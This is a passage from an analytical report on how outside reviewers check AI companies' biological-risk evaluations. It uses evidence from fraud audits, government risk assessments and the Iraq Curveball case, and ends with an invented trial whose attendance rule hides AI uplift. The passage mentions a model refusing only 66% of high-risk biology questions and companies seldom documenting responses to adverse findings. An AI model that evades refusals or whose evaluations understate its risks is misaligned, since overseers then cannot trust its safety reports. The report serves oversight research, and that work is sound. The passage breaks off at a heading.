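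The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about fraud cases they have investigated. The 2024 survey covers 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and just over half of the tips came from employees. Outside auditors uncovered 3%, although more than 80% of the victims had outside auditors.

| | Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Association of Certified Fraud Examiners |
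|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Alleged deception of investors by large US companies | Fraud by people against the organisations they work for |
| Cases | 216 | 1,921 |
| Exposed by employees | 17% | about 22% |
| Exposed by outside auditors | 10% | 3% |

These percentages measure different things. About nine in ten of the examiners' cases involved theft or misuse of an employer's assets, and only 5% involved false accounts. The median loss was $145,000, too small to matter in a large company's accounts, so its auditors would have little reason to look for it. The auditors' 10% in the American study is more worrying, because auditors are supposed to notice false accounts.

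Both studies omit undiscovered frauds. *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how many there are, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen. The firm's former clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists, investors and regulators were also watching these companies. This made fraud at these companies more likely to be discovered than fraud elsewhere.

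If Andersen's clients had been committing fraud as often as other companies, the fraud rate cancels out of this ratio:

(frauds exposed per 100 other companies) / (frauds exposed per 100 former Andersen clients) = (ordinary chance of exposure) / (chance under heavy scrutiny)

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The estimate relies on comparing former Andersen clients, which came under heavy scrutiny, with other companies. Suppose frauds were exposed at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients and 3 of every 100 other companies. The ordinary chance of a fraud being exposed would then be a third of the chance under heavy scrutiny. Since the chance under heavy scrutiny can't be more than 100%, the ordinary chance would be at most a third. The real data also suggested a third.

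The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If Andersen had attracted fraudulent companies, that alone would have brought more frauds to light among its old clients, and the ordinary chance of exposure would be higher than a third. The three economists argue from the companies' earlier records that Andersen had not attracted such companies. If they are right, and auditors expose about a tenth of the frauds that come to light, then auditors expose roughly one in thirty of all frauds.

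The method could work for AI biology if a respected reviewer were discredited and others then re-examined everything it had approved. But with only a few dozen evaluations to compare, the estimate would be very rough.

The 2010 study also found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The US government shares the money it recovers with people who expose fraud against its programmes, and health care companies get much of their income from those programmes. Companies often retaliated against employees who spoke up. Staff can know about a problem long before an outsider does, so a review body should record how many of its findings began with a tip.

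### Errors that never reach the public

Auditors can fairly reply that these studies count only the frauds that audits failed to prevent. Suppose managers at 100 companies want to falsify their accounts. Effective audits deter 60 of them and make another 30 correct their figures before publication. The other ten publish false accounts, and auditors later expose one of them. If the audits are useless, all 100 publish false accounts, and auditors later expose ten. Auditors expose 10% of the published frauds in both cases, even though the effective audits prevented 90 frauds and the useless ones prevented none.

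There is good evidence that auditors correct accounts before publication. *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial Reporting?*, a 1994 review by William Kinney and Roger Martin, combined nine datasets covering more than 1,500 audits. The auditors' changes mostly reduced the profits and assets that companies had planned to report. If the changes had only fixed random errors, they would have raised the figures about as often as they lowered them. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016) found that Chinese companies' audited profits were a better guide to later profits than their pre-audit figures.

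Deterrence is harder to measure, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the audit. Benjamin Olken measured it in an experiment with more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building began, Olken had officials tell a randomly chosen group of villages that they would certainly be audited. He then sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what the roads should have cost. The share of spending that the engineers couldn't account for was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

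The engineers' estimates didn't depend on what the auditors found, so the auditors could have prevented theft without catching anyone. But villagers in the audited projects gave more jobs to relatives of local officials, perhaps because auditors were less likely to object to this. Power had complained of a similar shift towards whatever is easy to audit.

Brazil chose towns for audit by public lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that towns with an earlier audit had 8% less corruption when auditors returned, and that an audit made later legal action about 20% more likely. They think fear of legal consequences explains most of the improvement. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, too, the factories with the most to fear from the regulator cleaned up the most.

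Inspecting auditors may also have a deterrent effect. For years, some governments did not let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, even when the firms audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. The firms it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive or had weak financial controls. The countries also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a lottery provides.

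A low share of discoveries therefore doesn't show that a review is useless. But a company that says its staff work more carefully because reviewers are coming should provide evidence, such as a list of what it corrected while preparing for the review. Without such evidence, a company whose reviewers had never found anything could make the same claim. The people audited in Indonesia and Brazil also faced possible consequences, and a biology review would need some as well, because a company has little to fear from reviewers whose findings it can ignore.

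### What AI companies did about adverse findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard looked for evidence of how AI companies respond when outsiders find a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which they published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about leading AI models and narrowed them down:

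| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings about leading AI models | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 (14%) |
| Of these, findings without one | 154 (86%) |

Casper and colleagues used the AI companies' own safety frameworks to judge what might be a hazard, so the companies can't easily object that the study held them to somebody else's standard. The researchers also set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to tailor them to the results.

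To count as responding, a company had to take a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to describe the step in public and explicitly link it to the outside finding. The 154 would therefore include a company that did nothing, one that quietly fixed a problem the next day, and one that announced a new filter without mentioning who had shown the need for it.

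The 14% counts only findings with a documented response, and companies may have fixed a much larger share. If they fixed half of the other 154 findings without disclosing it, they responded properly to 102 of the 179, or 57%. If they fixed none of them, the figure stays at 14%. The public evidence doesn't show which is closer, and the Belfer Center study concludes only that there is "limited public evidence" of consistent responses.

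Companies have ordinary reasons not to document a fix. A detailed announcement could help an attacker who is still using an older version, and crediting an outside group might encourage others to demand a reply. Sometimes the company replaces the model before anyone needs to repair it. It may also have a good argument that the finding is wrong. The newest findings in the study were about three months old when the study was published, so some responses may have come too late to be counted.

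The count could also be too high, because a new safeguard can qualify as a response under the study's definition even if nobody has tested whether it works. For example, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biological questions. If OpenAI announced that it had improved the filters, a new refusal rate from SecureBio would be better evidence of improvement than the announcement alone.

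Governments did little more than the companies. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented effect on policy, and only one of those involved binding action. Most evaluators cannot require a company to respond. The study compares evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal rules on access, company responses, repairs, verification and follow-up.

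The study covers published reports, so it can't show how companies respond to confidential ones. They might fix more problems when they haven't been embarrassed in public, or fewer because nobody outside is waiting for an answer. People can ask a company what it did about a public finding, but after a secret review they usually don't know there was anything to fix.

### A record that a secret review could publish

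Audit regulators already publish a good deal about confidential work. The FRC's *Key Findings and Good Practice Report* describes faults in individual audits without naming the company or the auditor, because the law keeps the inspection reports confidential. The FRC's annual review also lists findings by subject. For example, inspectors found faults in 49% of the audits where they checked whether assets had lost value. The percentage excludes audits where inspectors did not check this. Including them would have made the auditors look better than they were.

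A biology panel could publish something similar. Here is an invented record of eight confidential reviews, using the five kinds of error that an evaluation may contain:

| Kind of error | Reviews that looked for it | Errors found | Corrected before the verdict | Reversed the company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threat model | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing part of the system | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
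| Weak test design | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Data or grading | 6 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Conclusion too strong | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Readers can learn a lot about the panel from this table, and nothing in it would help anyone make a weapon. Companies corrected every data and grading error, and none of those corrections changed a conclusion. They did not fix seven of the nine weak test designs, perhaps because repeating a trial takes months. Reviewers did not examine the threat model in five of the eight reviews, so finding only one threat-model error is no reason to think the threat models were sound.

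The columns need definitions that the panel publishes before it starts. "Reversed" could mean that the company changed its threshold determination or its risk rating. "Corrected" should mean that a reviewer has checked the new version, because a company may promise a correction and forget about it. Most of the other useful facts are also just numbers:

- how the panel or the company chose which evaluations to review
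- how many findings were in the panel's draft, how many it dropped before the final report, and who asked it to
- how many findings the company disputed
- how many reviewers dissented from a verdict, and in how many reviews
- how many fixes the panel tested again, and how many of those worked

The panel should keep a finding in this record after the company fixes the problem. Otherwise the record would mislead anyone counting the panel's discoveries, as the summary of METR's updated review would.

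Some counts should be published only after a delay. If a panel announces that a company has an uncorrected gap in its biological filters, attackers may go looking for it. US law has a useful rule for this kind of problem. The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret, but it can publish them if the firm hasn't dealt with them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released such passages from two older reports. The rule gives firms a reason to fix problems and protects them from embarrassment if they do.

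Twelve months would be too long for AI, where a company may replace a model well before then. The real delays in auditing are even longer. Ho (2025) reports in *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* that in March 2025 the PCAOB published criticisms from its 2020 inspection of EY. Three months might suit a biology review better. If a gap is still open at the deadline, the panel shouldn't publish details that could help an attacker. It could tell a government body and say publicly that the company missed the deadline.

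The PCAOB's rule also means that the public never learns about criticisms that a firm dealt with in time, so inspectors seem to have found fewer problems than they did. A biology panel could avoid this by counting every finding in its next annual total and withholding only the description. If the panel reviews only a handful of companies, an annual total may still reveal who made the mistake. Combining several years would hide the company's identity better, but the record would be out of date by the time it was published. For most errors of grading or wording, it would be simpler for companies to agree in advance to be named.

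## What reviewers of government biological assessments caught and missed

A review body's record shows the errors it reported, but not the ones it missed. Someone can find those only by checking the work later, with better information or enough published detail, and this has happened for four US government assessments. The National Research Council, the part of the National Academies that advises the government on science, reviewed three of them. Its committees found serious faults in a secret assessment of bioterrorism and in public assessments of two laboratories. In the fourth case, the intelligence agencies agreed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but it had none.

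### A secret ranking of biological threats

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the biological threat to the country. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 bacteria, viruses and toxins by how many people terrorists might kill with them, to guide spending on research and medicines. DHS then paid the National Research Council to recommend improvements to the method, and the Council appointed a committee of 13.

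The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) described the assessment's approach as "for the most part" consistent with accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety. The report was based entirely on two days of briefings, because the committee had not received the assessment in time.

The members then read the assessment and interviewed the people who made it. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) lists fundamental concerns, including mathematical and statistical mistakes that "corrupted results".

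DHS's contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, had used a 17-step event tree, a branching diagram in which each path is one possible sequence of events. Experts gave a probability for each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence, and multiplying that chance by the expected deaths gives the sequence's contribution to the total risk.

This works for mechanical failures in a reactor, but terrorists choose what to attack, and the committee thought that DHS had failed to allow for their choices. Suppose experts think an attacker is equally likely to strike either of two buildings, and that an attack on either would kill 100 people. The government then protects one building so well that an attack there would kill only 20. If the probabilities stay at 50%, expected deaths fall from 100 to 60. But an attacker who notices the new defences will go to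 the other building, and expected deaths stay at 100. The committee wanted DHS to work out attackers' choices from their aims and the defences they could see, instead of asking experts for fixed probabilities at the start.

The report's technical chapter, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, also checks some of the formulas. One was meant to give the number of attacks a group would carry out before somebody stopped it. If λ is the chance that each further attack succeeds, the expected total after a first success is:

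1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

DHS's report gave the total as 1 + λ / (1 + λ)². When λ is 1, nobody ever stops the group and the total should be infinite, but this formula gives 1.25. After the committee pointed that out, it received a second formula, 1 + λ / (1 − λ)², which was also wrong. For λ = 0.9, the committee's example, the correct total is 10, but the first formula gives 1.25 and the second gives 91.

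DHS had also divided every agent's risk by the total for all agents, so the results showed only relative risk. If one agent would cause 300 deaths on average and another 100, their shares are 75% and 25%. A new alarm system that cut both figures by two thirds would leave the shares unchanged, so the ranking would not help officials decide whether to buy it. The committee could not recover the original numbers and wrote that nobody could reproduce any of the results. Secrecy did not justify leaving out the original numbers, since the relative figures were classified too.

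### DHS's reply

The Council gave DHS a draft in January 2008 to check for secrets, and officials also sent back a long technical rebuttal. DHS (2008) said that the draft advised against using the assessment "as a basis for decision making" until DHS had corrected the faults, and that this advice rested on misunderstandings.

DHS admitted only the mistake in the formula for repeated attacks, which it called typographical. It argued that the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same amount and so left each agent's share of the total risk unchanged. But if the groups most likely to attack repeatedly also preferred certain agents, the error would have affected those agents' risk differently and changed the shares.

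DHS replied that its experts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated how likely terrorists were to make each choice. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed that attackers know which plan will do the most harm, when even the government's own modellers often don't. This is a good criticism of the alternatives, but it doesn't fix the original method, because a probability that an expert gave in 2006 will not change when the government builds a new defence in 2007.

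DHS's strongest objection was probably to the criticism of its disease models. The committee had criticised a type of model that follows an infection through a population, saying it needed more data than anyone had. DHS answered that the 2006 assessment used this type for only six of the 28 agents, and that the committee had looked at plans for the 2008 version. It also said that much of the criticism in the committee's draft came from an email by a visiting epidemiologist who had heard part of one presentation. The published report thanks him for letting the committee paraphrase his remarks. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a journal summary of the findings by five committee members, uses anthrax to illustrate the lack of data for these models, although DHS lists anthrax among the agents it had modelled in another way.

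The Council had other experts review its draft, but they would have had trouble catching a mistake like this because, as DHS points out, they couldn't see the classified assessment and had only the committee's description of it. Readers have the same difficulty with another dispute, over whether the probabilities DHS sampled added up to one. The committee and an outside reviewer thought they didn't. DHS said its appendices explained how it had split each many-way choice into a series of two-way choices, which would solve the problem. Only someone with the appendices can settle this dispute, though anybody can check the formula for repeated attacks.

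The experts on both sides came from a small group. The committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, had written one of the alternative models it recommended, and DHS complained that he had been promoting it at conferences. DHS had asked leading risk analysts for their opinion of the committee's main objection, and it listed among them Vicki Bier, who reviewed the Council's draft, and John Garrick, who oversaw that review.

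The Council published its report anyway. After the security review, the committee made a few changes to statements that readers might misinterpret (National Research Council, 2008). In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated" advice, which left it to decide what counted as credible. DHS had already added economic and agricultural losses to its 2008 assessment but kept its basic approach. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the 2008 changes would alter the committee's judgement.

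### Laboratories in Boston and Kansas

The other two assessments were public, and the agencies that wrote them had less say over what happened next.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was funding a laboratory in Boston's South End where Boston University would study the most dangerous pathogens. The NIH's draft assessment found that the risk to the public was very low, and no higher in the city than at a suburban or rural site. Massachusetts asked the Council to check the draft after a court challenge to the state's approval of the project (CIDRAP News, *Panel faults NIH risk assessment for Boston biodefense lab*, 2007).

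The Council's committee read the draft and sent NIH written questions, including why it had not considered deliberate release, which Massachusetts had asked it to do. The committee concluded that the analysis was "not sound and credible". The National Research Council's *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* (2007) explains that the pathogens NIH chose did not represent a worst case, and that it should have included some that spread easily. NIH's choice of pathogens could have decided the comparison between sites in advance, because a disease that hardly passes from person to person will cause about as many cases in a city as in a village, however good the model is.

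NIH had consulted people in Boston when choosing the pathogens, and the committee praised it for this. NIH mentioned the praise in its press release (NIH, 2007). Yet the consultation seems to have produced the weak list of pathogens, so a reviewer who checked only whether NIH had consulted the community would have approved the step that went wrong.

The committee rejected the argument for the Boston site, but it did not show that the site was dangerous or say whether it was the wrong place for the laboratory. NIH later asked the same committee to advise on new studies, and the laboratory did not receive final approval for its most dangerous work until 2017.

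DHS planned to build a laboratory in Kansas cattle country to study animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease. Congress's auditors had criticised its analysis, so Congress withheld the construction money until DHS had assessed the site and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment. In *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), the Council's committee found that DHS had left out ordinary hazards, such as the daily cleaning of rooms for large animals, and the nearby veterinary clinics and football stadium, which could help an escaped virus spread. Although DHS had not presented its results this way, the committee used DHS's own figures to calculate a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth disease would escape and infect animals outside at some point in 50 years.

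Congress withheld the money again and ordered a second assessment and a second review. DHS changed the design and improved the analysis, and its new estimate for the same 50 years was 0.11%, more than 600 times lower than the first. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) calls the new version "a substantial improvement". But the committee did not believe the number, because it thought DHS had been too optimistic about human error and had treated connected failures as independent.

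That last fault can make a risk look far smaller than it is. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards will fail at once in one use in a million. If half of the first safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the second, such as a power cut, both will fail in one use in 2,000, or 500 times as often.

Both Kansas assessments excluded terrorism and other malicious acts, so the reviewers could not assess those risks. The government built the laboratory, which opened in 2023.

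### The laboratories in Iraq

Before October 2002, US intelligence agencies had estimated that Iraq could have biological weapons. In a joint estimate that month, they said with "high confidence" that it had them, and that it could make more in mobile plants. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a 2005 report to President Bush, attributes this change largely to one man.

Curveball was the American code name for an Iraqi chemical engineer who had gone to Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed on what he said to the Defense Department's human-intelligence service, but would not let the Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense service distributed almost 100 of his reports without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that analysts should decide whether to believe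 him. The analysts could see that his descriptions made technical sense, but they could not judge whether he had seen the things he described. This was a form of decoupling, in which each group left part of the checking to another.

Some people did doubt him:

- In May 2000 an American official met him once and noticed that he had a bad hangover. He also spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.
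- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants used. Analysts guessed that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of his story.
- That autumn a German representative told a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing things. He added that his service would deny this if anyone asked.

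The CIA did not share its reports on Curveball's behaviour with analysts at other agencies. In the joint estimate, those analysts read that the evidence on mobile plants came from "multiple sensitive sources". Those sources were Curveball, who supplied about a hundred reports, and three other people, who supplied one each. The Defense service had already declared one of the three a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, so analysts started using it again two months later. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

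The CIA held something close to a review on 19 December 2002. An operations officer argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to the places he described. The analyst who worked on Iraq's biological weapons replied that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting looked to the analyst for answers, and the analyst's view prevailed, even though she was in effect reviewing her own work.

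His summary of the meeting gave five reasons to believe Curveball. One was that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design, with the comment "it works". According to *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006), the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated this claim and concluded that the contractors had apparently made only drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a plant was possible.

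On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile plants to the United Nations as fact. He and his staff had spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech, but nobody had told him about the doubts over Curveball. The senior CIA officer from the lunch says he warned the agency's director and deputy director in the days before the speech. Both say they do not remember this. The WMD Commission could not establish who was right, but it found that criticism of Curveball "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as the criticism moved up the agency.

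American troops invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found two suspicious trailers, which turned out to be for making hydrogen. Investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year the secret programme supposedly began, and that he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a plant. The CIA did not question him until March 2004, when he couldn't explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

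### Why the agencies' agreement added so little

The agencies could disagree in the estimate, and they did on other subjects. Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department disputed the claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. But no other agency had its own evidence about the mobile plants or had heard much of the case against Curveball.

Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure that the plants exist, and that a source of this kind is three times as likely to report them if they exist as if they don't. One such report should make the reader 75% sure. Reports from four independent sources would raise the odds to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. But if four agencies read the same man's reports and all find them plausible, the reader should still be only about 75% sure. The Kansas committee had objected to the same mistake when DHS treated connected failures as independent.

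Analysts also counted contrary evidence as support. The CIA told one policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden the plants. A failed search should at least slightly lower confidence that the plants existed. If someone was 80% sure and the inspectors had a 30% chance of finding any plants that existed, the failure should have lowered that confidence to 74%.

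The Commission blamed poor collection and analysis and found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. Critics have pointed out that the Commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

### Directive 203

The intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis in 2007, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and revised them in 2015. The revised directive requires analysts to be objective, independent of politics and timely, to use all available sources, and to meet nine standards of good practice. Four of the nine are directly relevant to the Iraq estimate.

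| What analysts must do | What happened in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Describe how good and how credible the sources are | The estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources" when nearly all the reports came from one man |
| Explain how uncertain the judgement is, and why | Readers saw "high confidence" and not how little evidence supported it |
| Keep evidence separate from assumptions | Analysts assumed that Iraq still had secret programmes and read the evidence accordingly |
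| Consider other explanations | Analysts took the failed searches as a sign of concealment |

The directive also assigns percentage ranges to probability words. "Likely", for instance, means 55% to 80%. AI companies and their reviewers could usefully do the same for "low" and "very low" risk.

Agencies must check their reports against these standards, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also checks them. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2019), in *ODNI as an Analytic Ombudsman*, point out that this relies on the assumptions that reviewers apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements.

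Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested the first assumption in *Better Together* (2019). Fifteen people rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on the directive. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, even after training. Averages across several raters were much more consistent, and the researchers recommend at least three raters for each report.

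Averaging raters' scores helps because their individual quirks cancel out. Suppose one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfectly repeatable. A standard formula then gives a reliability of 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.67, for the average of three raters. But a more repeatable average isn't necessarily more correct, since the raters may share a blind spot.

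The evidence that good scores go with accurate judgements is thinner. In *Validating a Forced-Choice Method for Eliciting Quality-of-Reasoning Judgments* (2023), Marcoci, Webb and colleagues showed people pairs of written arguments about problems with known answers and asked which was better reasoned. Novices chose the argument with the more accurate answer 62% of the time and experts 74%, when guessing would give 50%. So people who judge reasoning can pick up something about accuracy. But they were comparing pairs, not scoring reports against the directive, and some may have worked out the answer first, which a reviewer of a real intelligence report or threshold determination can't do. Nobody seems to have published a test that scores real intelligence reports against the directive and compares the scores with what turned out to be true.

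Such scoring might not have stopped the Iraq estimate either. A rater who had only the text would have read that several sources supported the claim and that the main one was credible, and might have given the estimate a good mark for describing its sources. Only someone who checked the CIA's files on Curveball could have seen that the description was misleading.

### Comparing the cases

| Review | What reviewers saw | What they did | Could they reject the conclusion? | Published? |
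|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism, interim (2007) | Briefings only | Judged the method as DHS described it | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism, final (2008) | The secret assessment and the people behind it | Checked formulas and assumptions | Yes | Yes, after DHS checked it for secrets |
| Boston (2007) | A public draft and NIH's written answers | Judged the choice of pathogens and the modelling | Yes | Yes |
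| Kansas (2010 and 2012) | DHS's public assessments | Looked for missing hazards and recalculated the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq's mobile plants (2002) | Reports of what Curveball had said, without most of the doubts | Judged whether his story was plausible | Yes, but most lacked the information to do so | Only a shortened version |

The two bioterrorism reports are the most useful comparison because the same committee judged the same assessment twice. It accepted the method after hearing briefings and rejected it after reading the document, which suggests that the deeper review found errors the briefings had not revealed. But DHS fairly objects that the committee already knew from the first briefings how DHS had handled terrorists' choices and relative risk. The committee had asked for a better treatment of those choices in its interim report, and it then had more than a year longer to think.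 Access to the document therefore explains the discovery of the wrong formula better than it explains the whole change of verdict.

Reviewers could find important faults without access to secrets. The Boston committee did so by asking which pathogens NIH had left out of a public draft. In the Iraq case, many people had clearances and access to secret reports, but they lacked a few particular facts about one source. The people who had those facts did not know how much depended on him. The CIA officer who heard about the breakdown over lunch thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources.

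The effect of the Council's reviews seems to have depended on who else was involved. DHS had commissioned the bioterrorism review and could choose which advice to follow. In Boston, NIH had to satisfy courts and a state government, and in Kansas, Congress was withholding the project's funding from DHS. Both agencies had to redo those assessments.

These cases show that a committee paid by an agency can read its secret assessment, reject it and publish the reasons, and that agencies full of experts can endorse a fabrication, but they don't show how often either happens. This section includes the Council's reviews because they found faults and published them, and the Iraq estimate because a war exposed it. A secret review that wrongly approved an assessment would leave nothing to study unless a war or a whistleblower exposed the mistake. Even if the Council's four final reports were a random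 sample, finding serious faults in all four would be compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. Nobody has gone back over the Boston or Kansas assessments to count the errors that the Council missed.

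## Worked example: judging a panel's approval of a confidential trial

This case is invented. An AI company wants to know whether its new model helps beginners with laboratory work, so it runs a confidential trial with 150 novices. Half can use the model and the internet, and the rest can use only the internet. Everyone gets eight weeks to finish a harmless task that stands in for part of making a weapon. Nine of the 75 people with the model finish, compared with six of the 75 without it.

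The company publishes these totals, announces "no significant uplift", and keeps everything else secret. Five eminent biologists with security clearances review the trial and call it "rigorous and sound". A government official has to decide how much to rely on their approval.

### What the published totals show

The success rate was 8% without AI and 12% with it, a difference of 4 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is:

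difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂]

With these numbers, the interval is 0.04 ± 0.096, or about −6 to +14 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible both with AI making novices slightly worse and with AI raising their success rate from 8% to 22%.

"No significant uplift" means only that this interval includes zero. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* why that can't establish "no uplift". A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed, assuming the treatment has no effect, so a high p-value can't be evidence for that assumption. According to Halsey, about half of scientific papers make this mistake.

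One of the methods Halsey recommends instead is a likelihood ratio, which shows that this trial provides little evidence either way. The company's totals are only about 1.2 times as likely if AI makes no difference (10% succeed in both groups) as if it doubles the success rate from 8% to 16%. Halsey cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence.

The trial even contains slight evidence of uplift. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* illustrates this point with a hypothetical study that gives the same result each time it is repeated. If the company ran its trial six times with identical results, each would show "no significant uplift", but the combined results would be 36 successes out of 450 without AI and 54 out of 450 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.046).

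A company that claims "no difference" has to say how large a difference would matter. *Time to restrict the use of p-values in Acta Orthopaedica* sets out the orthopaedic journal's rule that authors must define the smallest difference that matters to patients, and may claim "no difference" only if the 95% interval excludes every difference at least that large. Suppose the AI company's policy sets the threshold at an increase of 10 points. The trial's 95% interval runs to +14, so the trial fails. Halsey's version of the test uses a 90% interval, which here runs from −4 to +12, so the trial fails that too. With the same success rates, it would have needed about 135 people in each group to pass.

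The official can work all this out without a security clearance. The panel may be right that the trial was rigorous, but a rigorous trial can still be too small to answer the question.

### Six successes recorded as failures

Now suppose the totals are wrong. The company wanted to count people who dropped out as failures, so its analysis script counts anyone who attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions as a failure. Six people in the AI group finished the task in the sixth week, submitted samples that passed, and stopped coming. The script recorded them as failures. Nobody in the group without AI finished that early, so the rule changed only the AI group's total, which should have been 15.

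If AI makes people faster, a rule that penalises early finishers will hide part of its effect, even if nobody cheated. Hong and colleagues also required attendance at 35 of 39 sessions for their analysis of people who had completed the study, but they exempted anyone who had already passed all five tasks. In their trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the group without AI.

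| | As reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without AI | 6 of 75 (8%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| Finished with AI | 9 of 75 (12%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Difference | 4 points | 12 points |
| Rough 95% interval | −6 to +14 points | +1 to +23 points |
| Two-proportion z-test | p = 0.41 | p = 0.03 |
| Fisher's exact test, two-sided | p = 0.59 | p = 0.06 |
| Fisher's exact test, one-sided | p = 0.29 | p = 0.03 |

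At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the corrected trial is significant by two of these tests but not the third. The z-test uses a bell curve to approximate how much the two success rates would differ by chance. Fisher's test avoids this approximation by holding the total at 21 successes and calculating how often chance alone would divide them between the groups at least as unevenly as 15 and 6. The two-sided version counts uneven splits in either direction, while the one-sided version counts only those in which the AI group does better.

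Fisher's two-sided test is conservative here because the counts are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. A split of 15 and 6 gives p = 0.058, a split of 16 and 5 gives 0.017, and no result lies between them. With 21 successes, a threshold of 0.05 therefore produces false alarms only 1.7% of the time. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes the test's conservatism mainly to these jumps. One remedy is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 0.037 for the split of 15 and 6. *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (2026) notes that the mid-p value can closely approximate other exact tests that are better at detecting real differences.

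A company that chose its test after seeing the corrected totals could therefore pick the two-sided Fisher's test and announce "no significant uplift" again. The panel should ask for the dated analysis plan. Hong and colleagues first registered a one-sided z-test, then changed to a one-sided Fisher's test because so few people were succeeding. They registered the change before learning who was in which group. Under their test, the invented company's corrected result would be significant.

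Which participants are counted can matter as much as the choice of test. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group's lead in growing cells was not quite significant among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those who met the attendance rule (p = 0.025).

None of the three tests should be used to decide whether the model is safe to release. Even with a p-value of 0.06, the corrected result isn't reassuring. People with AI succeeded two and a half times as often as people without it, and the best estimate of the difference is above the 10-point threshold in the company's own policy.

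### Who would have found the six

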